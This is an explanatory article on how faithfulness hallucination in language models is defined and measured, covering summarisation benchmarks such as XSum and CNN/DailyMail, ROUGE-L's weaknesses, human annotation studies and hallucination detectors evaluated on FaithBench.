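# Measuring faithfulness hallucination in language models with summarisation, reading comprehension and instruction-following tests

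## What is a faithfulness hallucination, and which tests are used to measure it?

A faithfulness hallucination is a language model output that departs from the context supplied in the prompt. This context includes both documents, such as an article to summarise or a passage to answer questions about, and instructions, such as a list of requirements for a letter. The output may contradict the context, add something the context does not support, or ignore it.

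Faithfulness is agreement with the supplied context, whereas factuality is agreement with facts about the world. An output can have either without the other. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a document that says the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. If the user asks where the Games took place according to the document, the answer "Paris" is unfaithful even though the Games were held there, and the faithful answer, "on Mars", is false.

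Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) point out in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* that some earlier authors treated the source document as the "fact", and so wrote "factuality" where others wrote "faithfulness". Researchers also use "faithfulness" to mean whether the reasoning a model writes out reflects the computation behind its answer, which is not the sense meant here.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic errors

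Most of the finer distinctions come from research on summarisation. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) count any part of a summary as hallucinated if the document does not support it, though they allow paraphrase and anything a reader could infer. They divide these errors into intrinsic errors, which misrepresent material from the document, and extrinsic errors, which add material that the document does not contain.

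Their running example is a news article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. One system's summary included the phrase "former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article is about the mayoralty and mentions Khan as the likely rival, but it does not support calling him a former mayor, so the error is intrinsic. Another system dated the election to 2016. The article gives no year, so the date is extrinsic, but it is correct and also appears in the reference summary, the human-written summary with which researchers compare the model's.

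In 2020, Maynez and colleagues reported no consensus on whether a true addition of this kind is a fault. They argued for tolerating such additions, because a good sports report draws on knowledge of the game that is not in the match record. Ji and colleagues found that most published work treated such additions more cautiously, because a reader cannot check them against the source. The added year is unfaithful under the definition above, even if it is true. This strict standard will sometimes count a summary as unfaithful even though a reader would prefer it.

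Papers also draw the boundary between the two types differently. Ji and colleagues call an error intrinsic only if it contradicts the source, and extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. By that rule, the claim about Khan probably becomes extrinsic, since the article neither confirms nor denies it. Bang and colleagues redefine an extrinsic hallucination as one that is inconsistent with the model's training data, which requires no source document. Counts of "extrinsic" errors from different papers may therefore cover different kinds of error. The older, document-based definition is the relevant one for summaries.

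### From documents to instructions

The summarisation researchers had documents in mind. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, widened the idea to cover general-purpose assistants, in a taxonomy that many later papers adopted (the journal version dates from 2025). They divide hallucination into factuality hallucination and faithfulness hallucination, and split the second into three kinds:

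- Instruction inconsistency: the user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model replies that the capital is Paris.
- Context inconsistency: the passage places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, and the summary places it in mountain ranges.
- Logical inconsistency: the model correctly reduces an equation to 2x = 8 and then concludes that x = 3.

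Only unintended departures count, so a refusal on safety grounds is not a hallucination. Logical inconsistency has little to do with the supplied context, and none of the six tests below targets it. The first item on the list matters most because it counts a failure to follow instructions as a kind of hallucination.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal et al., 2025) proposes that calling an output a hallucination requires a reference world W, which fixes what counts as true, and a conflict policy P, which decides which source takes precedence when sources disagree. Given an input x, an output y is a hallucination if and only if it contains at least one claim c for which the truth function T(x, c), computed under W and P, is false. Suppose the prompt states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address.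 A summarisation researcher would call this a hallucination because they would take the prompt as W, while a researcher who tests general knowledge would take the real world as W and call the reply correct.

Under the formula, a claim that the document neither supports nor rules out gets the value "unknown", and it counts as a hallucination only if the evaluator also stipulates that the document is complete. Some extrinsic errors may therefore not be counted. An essay that runs fifty words over its limit need not make any false claim, so the extra length alone is not a hallucination either. Liu and colleagues list instruction-following errors separately, as cases where the model gets the facts right but does not follow the goal.

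Researchers still disagree about how to classify hallucinations. *HAD* (2025), a taxonomy for training hallucination detectors, counts a missed format, length or tone as a faithfulness hallucination, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, still divides hallucinations into factuality and faithfulness. Bang and colleagues object to that division because they think a factual error is not a hallucination if the model is repeating its training data. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) objects that the division conflates the source of an error with the standard for judging it. Neither objection gives much reason to doubt the central example of a faithfulness hallucination, in which a model contradicts a document it was given. The case for including failures to follow instructions is weaker, and two of the six tests measure those failures.

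### The Hallucinations Leaderboard

The six tests are treated as a group largely because of one project. In 2024, researchers at the University of Edinburgh, the AI platform company Hugging Face and several other institutions launched a public ranking of language models by their tendency to hallucinate. They described it in a Hugging Face blog post and a paper, both titled *The Hallucinations Leaderboard*. They used existing datasets, which they had found while compiling an online list of work on hallucination detection, and ran them through the EleutherAI Language Model Evaluation Harness, a standard program for testing models.

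*The Hallucinations Leaderboard* (Hong, Gema and colleagues, 2024) follows Huang and colleagues in sorting the datasets into factuality and faithfulness. The paper reports on 20 openly available models and 15 tasks. The models it names have between 125 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and it excludes closed models such as GPT-4 because of their cost. The results reflect what models could do in 2023 and are now more dated than the grouping of the tests.

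Most of the datasets were first built for another purpose. CNN/DailyMail started as a reading test. In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) took news articles with their bullet-point summaries and made each question by blanking out one name in a bullet point. They worried that a model could fill many blanks without reading the article. For example, "cancer" is a safe guess for a headline about a bra that helps to beat breast X. So they replaced every name in the article and question with a marker such as "ent212" and reshuffled the markers each time, so that a model could find the answer only by using the article.

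Other researchers later turned the same material into a summarisation dataset. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) restored the real names so that models would work on ordinary text, which removed the device that had forced them to rely on the article. The leaderboard's paper cites this version. See and colleagues designed a model that could copy words from the source, partly to avoid garbling details, but their scores measured how closely a summary resembled the reference summary.

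*Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) introduced XSum, a summarisation task designed so that a system could not solve it by copying sentences. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata collected 226,711 BBC articles, removed the introductory sentence from each and used it as the reference summary. About 36% of the distinct words in these references do not occur in the rest of the article, against 17% for CNN and for the Daily Mail. This makes XSum a good test of rewording, but it also means that a reference summary can contain facts missing from the text given to the model.

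RACE consists of questions from English exams for Chinese students. SQuAD 2.0, the second version of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, fits the leaderboard's purpose better because it includes questions that cannot be answered from the passage. MemoTrap fits better still because each item contains an instruction that conflicts with a familiar phrase. The leaderboard uses the version of MemoTrap from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. IFEval, short for Instruction-Following Evaluation, checks whether a response meets explicit requirements.

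The table gives the settings from Hong and colleagues. ROUGE-L, one of the ROUGE word-overlap scores, is based on the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both summaries. Exact match counts an answer as right only if it matches an accepted answer exactly after minor clean-up.

| Test | What the model receives | What it must produce | Score | Failure that counts as unfaithful |
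|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | A BBC article | A one-sentence summary | ROUGE-L against the article's original opening sentence | A summary that contradicts the article or adds to it |
| CNN/DailyMail | A news article | A summary of several sentences | ROUGE-L against the published bullet points | The same as for XSum |
| RACE | An exam passage, a question and four answers | A choice of one answer | Accuracy | An answer that the passage does not support |
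| SQuAD 2.0 | A Wikipedia passage and a question, after four worked examples | A short answer, or an indication that the passage has none | Exact match | A wrong answer, or any answer where the passage has none |
| MemoTrap | An instruction at odds with a known phrase, such as to end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" | A choice between two endings | Accuracy | The memorised ending, "fonder" |
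| IFEval | A request with explicit constraints, such as at least 300 words and no commas | A full response | Share of prompts on which the response meets every constraint | A breach of any constraint |

For the two summarisation tests, the last two columns do not match. ROUGE-L compares the model's summary with a reference summary, not with the article, so it penalises a false statement only for wording that differs from the reference. The blog post also lists FactKB and BERTScore-Precision as checks on agreement with the article, but Hong and colleagues kept ROUGE-L for their main results. The blog post puts two worked examples before each item in XSum, CNN/DailyMail and RACE, while the paper uses none, so scores from the two versions are not interchangeable.

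The wording of the prompts also matters, because the tests assume that the supplied text is what Liu and colleagues call the reference world, but mostly leave the model to infer this. The XSum prompt consists of the article and a request to summarise it in one sentence, with no instruction to leave out what the article does not contain. The SQuAD 2.0 prompt has a title, a background passage and a question. Its fixed wording does not mention abstention, that is, declining to answer because the passage lacks the answer, so a model could learn of that option only from the worked examples.

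### The faithfulness score

Hong and colleagues give each model a single faithfulness score, which is the unweighted average of the six results in the table and three others, from NQ-Swap, FaithDial and HaluEval-QA. In NQ-Swap, the model answers a question using a passage in which the original answer has been replaced with another name of the same type, and it is marked right if it gives the replacement. In FaithDial, the model judges whether a line of dialogue is a hallucination, given some background knowledge, and in HaluEval-QA it does the same for an answer to a question. These last two tests measure how well a model spots errors in a text it is given, which is a different skill from avoiding them in its own writing.

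A plain average counts a point of ROUGE-L the same as a point of accuracy, although the two scales have little in common. A model that chose at random would score about 25 on RACE and 50 on each of MemoTrap, FaithDial and HaluEval-QA. Even with zero on the other five tests, it would average 19, compared with the scores of about 32 to 44 that Hong and colleagues list for real models. On XSum, a summary that copies the one sentence of the article that best matches the reference can hardly be unfaithful, yet Narayan and colleagues calculated that this method scores about 23 on ROUGE-L.

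NQ-Swap also shows the role of parametric knowledge, which is what a model learned in training and can recall without the supplied context. In one item, the altered passage says that Hugh S. Johnson voiced Max in *A Goofy Movie*, but the real actor is Jason Marsden. Llama-2-7b, a base model trained only to predict text, answered "Jason Marsden". Llama-2-7b-chat, the instruction-tuned version, which developers trained further to follow instructions, answered "Hugh S". One item is not enough to show how the two models differ in general, but it illustrates the conflict between parametric knowledge and the passage that several of the tests create.

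Entailment is another common tool in work on these tests. One text entails another if the truth of the first makes the second true. For example, a report that US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 entails that an Ebola vaccine was approved before 2020. It contradicts the statement that the first approval came in 2021, and it is neutral on whether China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine. These three outcomes correspond roughly to a faithful statement, an intrinsic error and an extrinsic error. Maynez and colleagues tried entailment as an automatic check on summaries.

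Rank correlation measures how similarly two tests rank the same models, whatever scales the tests use. It runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. For n models without ties, Spearman's version is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If two tests rank four models the same way except that the top two are swapped, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.8.

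## What do XSum and CNN/DailyMail scores say about a summary's faithfulness?

XSum and CNN/DailyMail both take their reference summaries from news websites. XSum uses the opening sentence of a BBC article, which the article's author typically writes, according to Narayan and colleagues. CNN/DailyMail joins the article's bullet-point highlights into one summary. On average, an XSum reference has 23 words for an article of 431, a CNN reference has 46 for an article of 761, and a Daily Mail reference has 55 for an article of 653.

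The journalists who wrote the reference summaries in XSum and CNN/DailyMail were writing for website readers, so they had no reason to avoid facts that appear nowhere else in the article. This affects what a score on either dataset can mean.

### How ROUGE-L works

The shared series of words behind ROUGE-L is known as the longest common subsequence, and other words may come in between. If the subsequence has L words, the model's summary has m words and the reference has n words, then:

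- precision P = L/m, the share of the model's summary that matches the reference
- recall R = L/n, the share of the reference that the model's summary matches
- F1 = 2PR/(P + R), which simplifies to 2L/(m + n)

Researchers usually report F1, often multiplied by 100.

Suppose the reference is "The council has approved the new bridge", and one model writes "The council has rejected the new bridge". Six of the seven words match in order, so precision and recall are both 6/7 and F1 is about 0.86. Another model writes "Councillors voted for the new bridge". This summary is true, but its longest common subsequence with the reference is "the new bridge", so precision is 3/6, recall is 3/7 and F1 is about 0.46, just over half the false summary's score.

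A contradiction can therefore lower a summary's score as little as a synonym would, and a detail that isn't in the article can raise the score if the reference contains it.

### Why copying pays on one dataset and not the other

One XSum article describes a plane accident on a beach near Lisbon. It mentions a middle-aged man and a young girl in one place and a small recreational plane in another. The BBC's introduction combines these details and rewords them as "a man and a child" and "a light aircraft". This is typical of the dataset. About 83% of the two-word sequences in XSum references do not occur in the article, compared with 54% for CNN and for the Daily Mail.

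Narayan and colleagues measured how well a program would score if it only copied sentences from the article. Copying the first three sentences of each CNN article gave a ROUGE-L of 26, and copying the first four from the Daily Mail gave 37. Copying one sentence from each XSum article gave 12. Even the best possible choice of sentences scores only about 23 on XSum, compared with 47 on CNN and 51 on the Daily Mail.

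Hong and colleagues saw this effect in the first results of their leaderboard. GPT-JT 6B had one of the best ROUGE scores on CNN/DailyMail, and its summaries were close to copies of the articles' opening sentences. They were probably mostly faithful, but copying opening sentences would have scored badly on XSum. Llama 2 13B scored lower, apparently because it often produced a single token (a word or part of a word). Hong and colleagues suspected that the articles were too long for the model to process. A one-word output hardly misrepresents an article, so the low score reflected a technical failure and gave no information about faithfulness.

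Models also learn from their training data whether to copy or reword. In *FEQA*, Durmus, He and Diab (2020) compared the same model designs after training on each dataset. One design, from See and colleagues, was built to copy words from the source. When trained on CNN/DailyMail, it took about 70% of its sentences directly from the article, either as whole sentences or as unbroken pieces of one, and fewer than 1% of its words were new. When trained on XSum, it copied no sentences in either way, and 30% of its words were new.

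### Human judgements of XSum summaries

The most detailed evidence on XSum comes from Maynez and colleagues, who drew 500 articles at random from the test set. They collected summaries from four systems trained on XSum:

- PtGen, the copying model of See and colleagues
- TConvS2S, which Narayan and colleagues designed for XSum
- TranS2S, a Transformer (the type of network behind most current language models) trained from scratch
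- BertS2S, which has the same design as TranS2S but starts from BERT, a model already trained on a large body of text

Including the references, there were 2,500 summaries. Three trained annotators read each one beside its article, marked any words that the article did not support, and labelled each error as intrinsic or extrinsic. A summary counted as unfaithful only if all three had marked at least one word in common. The annotators agreed fairly well, with Fleiss's kappa of 0.67 to 0.73 (0 is agreement by chance and 1 is complete agreement).

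| Source of the summary | ROUGE-L | Intrinsic error (%) | Extrinsic error (%) | Either (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen | 23.8 | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 |
| TConvS2S | 25.8 | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 |
| TranS2S | 24.7 | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 |
| BertS2S | 31.3 | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 |
| Reference summaries | – | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 |

The last row is the most damaging for XSum as a test of faithfulness. More than three quarters of the reference summaries contained something the article did not support, about the same rate as for the systems. A model could therefore get a perfect ROUGE-L score only by reproducing summaries that are mostly unfaithful by this standard.

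Intrinsic errors were less than half as common in the references as in the systems' summaries, and some of those in the references were harmless. Maynez and colleagues give the example of an article that mentions both Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting them. A journalist who writes "President Obama" has combined the two in a way that the article alone does not justify. Maynez and colleagues attribute the systems' intrinsic errors to a poor understanding of the document as a whole.

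ROUGE-L had a Spearman correlation of only 0.16 with the annotators' judgements of faithfulness. In the same study, a classifier's estimate of how likely the article was to entail the summary had a correlation of 0.43. This is still moderate and may depend on the classifier, since Durmus and colleagues found no significant correlation when they used a different entailment model on their own data.

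Maynez and colleagues then used their classifier to choose, for each article, the summary with the highest entailment score from the four systems. The share of faithful summaries rose to 31.5%, from 26.9% for BertS2S, the best single system, while ROUGE-L fell from 31.3 to 28.9. Some of that drop was inevitable because the other three systems had much lower ROUGE-L scores. Even so, ranking the two methods by ROUGE-L would have put the less faithful one first.

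The article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London shows how this happens. A fifth system, based on an early GPT model, wrote of a bid by "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin" to become Labour's candidate. No such MP exists, and the party is also wrong. This summary scored 36.4 on ROUGE-L. TConvS2S scored 37.5, only about one point more, although it named the right man and said he would stand in the election. It also called him a "former" mayoral candidate, which the article does not confirm. The GPT summary dated the election to 2016. The article does not support that date, but the reference includes it, so it could have raised the summary's score.

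The summary with the highest ROUGE-L score for this article, 51.9, came from BertS2S and said only that Goldsmith would contest the election. BertS2S was also the best of the four systems on both ROUGE-L and faithfulness. ROUGE-L can therefore identify a clearly better system, at least among models of that period. It was less useful for the other three, since PtGen had the lowest ROUGE-L but the second-highest share of faithful summaries.

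### How CNN/DailyMail compares

Durmus and colleagues collected human judgements for both datasets, which allows a more direct comparison. They excluded sentences that copied all or an unbroken piece of an article sentence, since these were very likely to be faithful. They also excluded nonsensical sentences, because annotators in a pilot study could not agree on whether sentences like "Chelsea beat Chelsea 5-3" were faithful. Annotators then judged 200 of the remaining sentences for each model and dataset.

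On average, 70% of annotators called a sentence from the copying model faithful on CNN/DailyMail, compared with 40% for the same design on XSum. For BertSum, another system built on BERT, the average was 95% on CNN/DailyMail and 61% on XSum. The real gap between the datasets was probably wider for the copying model, because the study excluded the copied sentences that made up most of its CNN/DailyMail output.

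The type of error also differed. Models trained on CNN/DailyMail made relatively more intrinsic errors, which contradict the article, sometimes by joining pieces of it that do not belong together. One article reported the death of the world's oldest person, who was born on March 5, 1898, and a summary gave that date as the date of death. Models trained on XSum made relatively more extrinsic errors, which add material that is not in the article. One summary said that a basketball player had died in a helicopter crash, although the article gave his condition as unknown.

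ROUGE-L correlated weakly with these judgements on CNN/DailyMail, at 0.13, and on XSum the correlation was about 0.04 and not statistically significant. ROUGE-L probably does slightly better on CNN/DailyMail because both the references and the models' summaries stay closer to the article's wording, so a summary that overlaps with the reference is also likely to overlap with the article.

### The dispute over true additions

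Some researchers, including Maynez and colleagues, would not count true additions as faults. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) argue this at more length in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*. They cite an article on the distribution of asylum seekers in the EU that refers to "Mr Juncker". A model's summary called him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. The article did not include his title or first name, but both are correct and help a reader who does not know who Juncker is.

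Cao and colleagues also checked how often such additions are true. They took 800 summaries of XSum articles by BART, a pretrained model, and labelled all 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in them. The articles supported 68%. Another 15.5% were true additions, 14.8% were additions the annotators found false or could not confirm, and about 2% misrepresented something in the article.

These figures support the claim that many additions are harmless, but they are also the best evidence against it. A name or number that BART added was about as likely to be wrong or unverifiable as it was to be right.

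Maynez and colleagues asked annotators to check the unfaithful summaries against sources such as Wikipedia. Only about one in nine of those from BertS2S, the best system, was true. This figure is somewhat pessimistic, because all three annotators had to agree that a summary was true and a single false detail was enough to fail it. Maynez and colleagues presumed that the reference summaries were factual and did not check them in this way.

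It is reasonable to trust a BBC journalist's additions more than a model's, because the journalist presumably knew the story. But that concerns factuality, and a test whose references are full of additions is poorly suited to measuring faithfulness. ROUGE-L measures neither property, since an addition can raise the score if the reference also contains it and lowers precision if not, whether or not it is true.

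### The references beside newer models

Larger language models made the weakness of the references more obvious. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to judge summaries of 100 articles from each dataset, written by ten language models and two older systems trained specifically for summarisation. The annotators rated 84% of the CNN/DailyMail references as faithful, but only 37% of the XSum references. The largest instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 scored 99% on CNN/DailyMail and 97% on XSum when given only the article and a request for a summary.

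When Zhang and colleagues included five XSum articles and their reference summaries in the prompt as worked examples, that model's faithfulness on XSum fell from 97% to 77%. The model probably imitated the references, including their use of unsupported details. The two worked examples in the blog version of the Hallucinations Leaderboard may have had a similar effect on some summaries.

Zhang and colleagues also compared how ROUGE-L and the annotators ranked the models, using Kendall's rank correlation, which depends on how many pairs of models the two rankings put in the same order. For faithfulness, the correlation was 0.54 on CNN/DailyMail and −0.27 on XSum, so a higher ROUGE-L went with slightly less faithful summaries on XSum. The CNN/DailyMail result is of limited use because 12 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt had faithfulness ratings of 94% or more, which left little difference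 between most of them to detect.

To test whether better references would help, the same study paid freelance writers to summarise 50 articles from each dataset. For XSum, the writers saw the full article, including the introduction that the dataset removes, so they had less need to go beyond the text. Annotators rated 93% of a sample of the new summaries as faithful. With these summaries as references, the relation between ROUGE-L and faithfulness on XSum changed from negative to clearly positive. Much of the problem with XSum therefore comes from its references, but even with better ones, ROUGE-L does not compare the summary with the article.

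*References Matter* (2025) reports a similar weakness in CNN/DailyMail. It uses 100 articles for which earlier researchers had each collected ten extra summaries from crowd workers. The original highlights scored lower on word overlap with these summaries than the output of nearly every model tested, including systems from 2017 to 2019. This shows that the highlights are unusual as summaries, but not that they are unfaithful, because the test again measured only word overlap.

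The choice of reference also affects how models rank. The study scored 20 models by ROUGE-L against one randomly chosen reference per article, then repeated the process with other choices. The rankings had an average Kendall correlation of about 0.62, so roughly one pair of models in five changed order when only the references changed. CNN/DailyMail and XSum supply only one reference per article, so small differences between models on the leaderboard may also come from the choice of reference.

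*References Matter* also surveyed summarisation papers from major conferences in 2023 and 2024 and found that 79% used ROUGE. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) says measures like ROUGE are losing popularity because they correlate poorly with human judgement. These claims can both be true, since many authors report ROUGE alongside other measures.

In *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, Pu, Gao and Wan (2023) built new datasets for five summarisation tasks and found that evaluators preferred language models' summaries to human-written ones. The models also made fewer extrinsic errors than the human writers. They argued that most conventional research on summarisation was no longer necessary.

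More recently, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) found that human raters scored human-written references higher on faithfulness than summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open models. The five datasets cover Chinese novels, science news, groups of news articles on one event, recorded talks and EU law. The references' advantage grew when the researchers commissioned new human summaries that no model could have seen in training. None of the datasets is XSum or CNN/DailyMail, so these results do not show that the references in those two are faithful. They do suggest that human summaries did poorly in the 2023 comparison by Zhang and colleagues because of how the datasets were made, rather than because of the limits of human writers.

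On the science news dataset, the models scored higher than the human summaries when Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues used automatic tools to check each claim against the source document alone. The human summaries scored 0.69 and the models between 0.72 and 0.75, whereas on the other four datasets the human summaries led by about 0.06. The science writers had added background that was not in the research papers, and their score recovered once the tools could also check claims on the web. Under the strict definition of faithfulness, which counts even true additions as unfaithful, the models were more faithful on this dataset, although the human additions were mostly accurate.

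Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues also think many models were probably trained on XSum and CNN/DailyMail. This is a particular problem for XSum, because a model that has memorised the BBC's original introduction can reproduce details missing from the article in its prompt. Its ROUGE-L score will then rise because it relied on parametric knowledge instead of the supplied context.

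## How are unsupported statements in summaries detected, and how reliable is the detection?

Finding unsupported statements in a summary requires comparing the summary with the article, which ROUGE-L does not do. People can do this, but it takes time and money. Researchers have therefore built hallucination detectors, programs that take an article and a summary and return a score or a verdict on whether the article supports the summary.

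The early detectors relied on models for entailment or question answering. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, put this down to a shortage of human-labelled summaries on which to train a dedicated detector. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching documents and giving them to a model to answer from.)

### Entailment and question answering

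SummaC checks entailment sentence by sentence because entailment models are trained mostly on short texts and perform poorly on whole articles. It pairs each summary sentence with every article sentence and uses an entailment model to score each pair. The simplest version takes the highest score for each summary sentence and averages these scores to rate the whole summary.

This method can wrongly flag a faithful statement when its support is spread over several sentences. Suppose an article says "The factory opened in 1998. It employed 300 people." The summary "The factory that opened in 1998 employed 300 people" is faithful, but neither article sentence alone entails it. Averaging can also hide an error. If two summary sentences score 0.95 and a third, false one scores 0.05, the average is still 0.65.

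QAGS and FEQA, the detector that Durmus and colleagues introduced, generate questions that the summary answers, have a question-answering model answer them from the article, and compare the two sets of answers. This should catch the summary that gave the birth date of the world's oldest person as the date of death, because the model would find a different date in the article when asked when the person died.

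A detector of this kind can only catch errors that its questions cover, and the question-answering model also makes mistakes. Suppose a council approved a new bridge, but a summary says the council rejected it. When asked what the council rejected, the model may well answer "the new bridge" from the article as well as from the summary. The two answers will then match, so the question won't reveal the error.

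### Trained checkers and LLM judges

Later researchers trained models specifically for checking. AlignScore has up to 355 million parameters and, according to *FaithLens* (2025), learned from 4.7 million examples. It compares the summary with longer chunks of the article, which helps when the support is spread over neighbouring sentences. Because labelled data was scarce, MiniCheck was trained on examples that GPT-4 wrote to contain errors. Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, makes the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM). Vectara keeps most details of the training confidential, but the open version has 110 million parameters and learned partly from RAGTruth, a set of model outputs in which people marked unsupported words.

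An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model that is given the article and the summary and asked whether the article supports the summary. Some evaluators prompt the model for a verdict on the whole summary, and others have it reason step by step first. RAGAS, a widely used tool, splits the text into separate claims and has the model check each one. Google's FACTS Grounding leaderboard combines the verdicts of three judges from different companies.

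Small checkers remain in use partly because they are cheap. *FaithLens* introduces a checker with 8 billion parameters and reports that it costs $0.10 to run, compared with $15.30 for GPT-5.2 and $140.60 for o1.

### How researchers grade detectors

Researchers grade a detector by comparing its results with labels from human annotators. The usual score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unfaithful summaries that the detector flags and the share of faithful summaries that it passes. A detector that passes everything flags 0% of the unfaithful summaries and passes 100% of the faithful ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing.

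AggreFact, one of the main datasets for testing detectors, pools earlier collections of labelled summaries and converts their labels to a common form. Its most recent summaries come from models such as BART, which predate ChatGPT. LLM-AggreFact is broader, covering 11 tasks that include summarisation, dialogue and answers based on retrieved documents. RAGTruth and TofuEval contain outputs from GPT-3.5 and other models of that generation.

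Tamber and colleagues tested a range of detectors on four datasets. The table gives the balanced accuracy of six of them for whole summaries. Both LLM judges used the FACTS Grounding prompt. FaithBench is a set of deliberately difficult cases.

| Detector | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore-large | 72.7 | 52.8 | 57.4 | 50.3 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 52.6 |
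| MiniCheck, 355 million parameters | 74.2 | 66.3 | 54.4 | 55.0 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 81.6 | 82.6 | 76.3 | 65.9 |
| o3-mini as judge, high reasoning effort | 82.1 | 79.8 | 69.2 | 68.8 |

All six checkers look fairly similar on AggreFact. On RAGTruth, AlignScore drops almost to chance while GPT-4o improves slightly, so a small checker's good result on older summaries is weak evidence that it will do well on newer ones.

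Splitting summaries into claims helped some small checkers considerably. AlignScore rose from 52.8% to 67.9% on RAGTruth, and HHEM from 52.6% to 66.7% on FaithBench. But the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck did slightly worse on average with claims than with whole summaries. Tamber and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to split the summaries, which removes much of the small checkers' cost advantage.

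Flawed labels also limit these scores. *FaithLens* cites a 2025 check of LLM-AggreFact and the fact-checking dataset HoVer that found 9.1% of the examples were ambiguous and 6.6% had the wrong label, so even a perfect detector would lose several points on such data.

### FaithBench

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on the summaries they disagree about most. The team, led by Vectara, took summaries from the company's public leaderboard by ten models from eight families, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. Five detectors had judged these summaries: HHEM-2.1-Open, two checkers from Google, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges. The team counted a summary as challenging if the detectors disagreed about it, and kept only passages for which at least seven of the ten summaries were challenging. After removing passages with advertisements, stray captions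 or specialist sports terms, they had 75 passages and 750 summaries.

Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked every suspect phrase and gave it one of three labels:

- Unwanted: the passage contradicts the phrase, or the phrase is an addition that is neither inferable from the passage nor factual.
- Benign: the passage does not support the phrase, but general knowledge or common sense does, so a reader would accept it.
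- Questionable: people could reasonably disagree about whether it is a hallucination.

Each summary received the worst label given to any phrase in it, and a summary with no marked phrases counted as consistent. The benign label covers the true additions that Cao and colleagues defended, and counting it changes the ranking of models considerably. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for third place when only unwanted errors counted, with 48% of its summaries affected, but fell to seventh when benign and questionable ones counted too, with 83% affected. These rates are far higher than they would be on ordinary summaries, because FaithBench contains only difficult passages.

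Even specialists found the task hard. When they worked independently, their agreement on a batch, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, could be as low as zero, the level expected by chance. After discussion, alpha reached 0.75 for separating unwanted summaries from consistent ones, but only 0.58 when questionable summaries were a third category and benign ones counted as consistent.

Detectors did badly on *FaithBench*. In its 2024 preprint, which covered 660 summaries, the best detector had a balanced accuracy of 58%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo as a judge scored 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The final version tested more detectors. Most scored between 50% and 56%, and the best, RAGAS with GPT-4o, reached 62%. For nine of the 13 detectors, more than 70% of the mistakes were judging a summary consistent when it contained an unwanted error. The MiniCheck models flagged errors more readily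 and raised more false alarms.

The "near 50%" figure is largely a result of how the summaries were selected, at least for the five detectors used in the selection. If five detectors split three to two over a summary, either two or three of them are right, so their average accuracy can hardly be far from 50%. The figure is stronger evidence about AlignScore and MiniCheck, which were not used in the selection and still scored between 50% and 55%. However, the passages were chosen for their difficulty, and the same detectors scored above 70% on AggreFact.

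Asking a judge to reason step by step did not help in this study. GPT-4o scored 56% with a simple prompt and 52% with the step-by-step prompt from FACTS Grounding. Bao and colleagues suggest that models may hallucinate while reasoning, which leads to wrong judgements. But o1-mini, which was trained to reason before answering, beat GPT-4o with both prompts, so reasoning itself is probably not the problem.

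### Later results on FaithBench

GPT-4o's score of 65.9% in the table above is well over its results in the original study, although both tests draw on the same summaries. Tamber and colleagues dropped the benign and questionable summaries, and used the annotators' majority label instead of the worst label any annotator gave. Removing the disputed cases made the test easier. The wording of the prompts may also have differed.

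FaithJudge shows a judge nine of the ten summaries of a passage, with the errors that human annotators marked in them, before it assesses the tenth. With o3-mini as the judge, FaithJudge flagged 322 of the 396 unwanted summaries (81.3%) and passed 176 of the 203 consistent ones (86.7%). The average of the two rates is 84.0%, compared with 68.8% for the best judge without such examples. Adding other judges and taking a majority vote lowered this average to about 80%.

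This improvement depends on people having already annotated summaries of the same passage. Models often make similar mistakes on one text, so the annotated examples may help partly by showing the judge where errors are likely. FaithJudge therefore suits a fixed set of articles on which researchers repeatedly test new models, and it can't check a summary of an article that has no annotated summaries. It was also unreliable on the kind of additions researchers disagree about, flagging 34 of the 84 benign summaries and passing the other 50.

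These judges date from 2024 and early 2025, and stronger models may do better. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) still uses FaithBench as one of nine test sets for detectors that must identify the exact words at fault, which is harder than judging the summary as a whole.

### How far to trust the human labels

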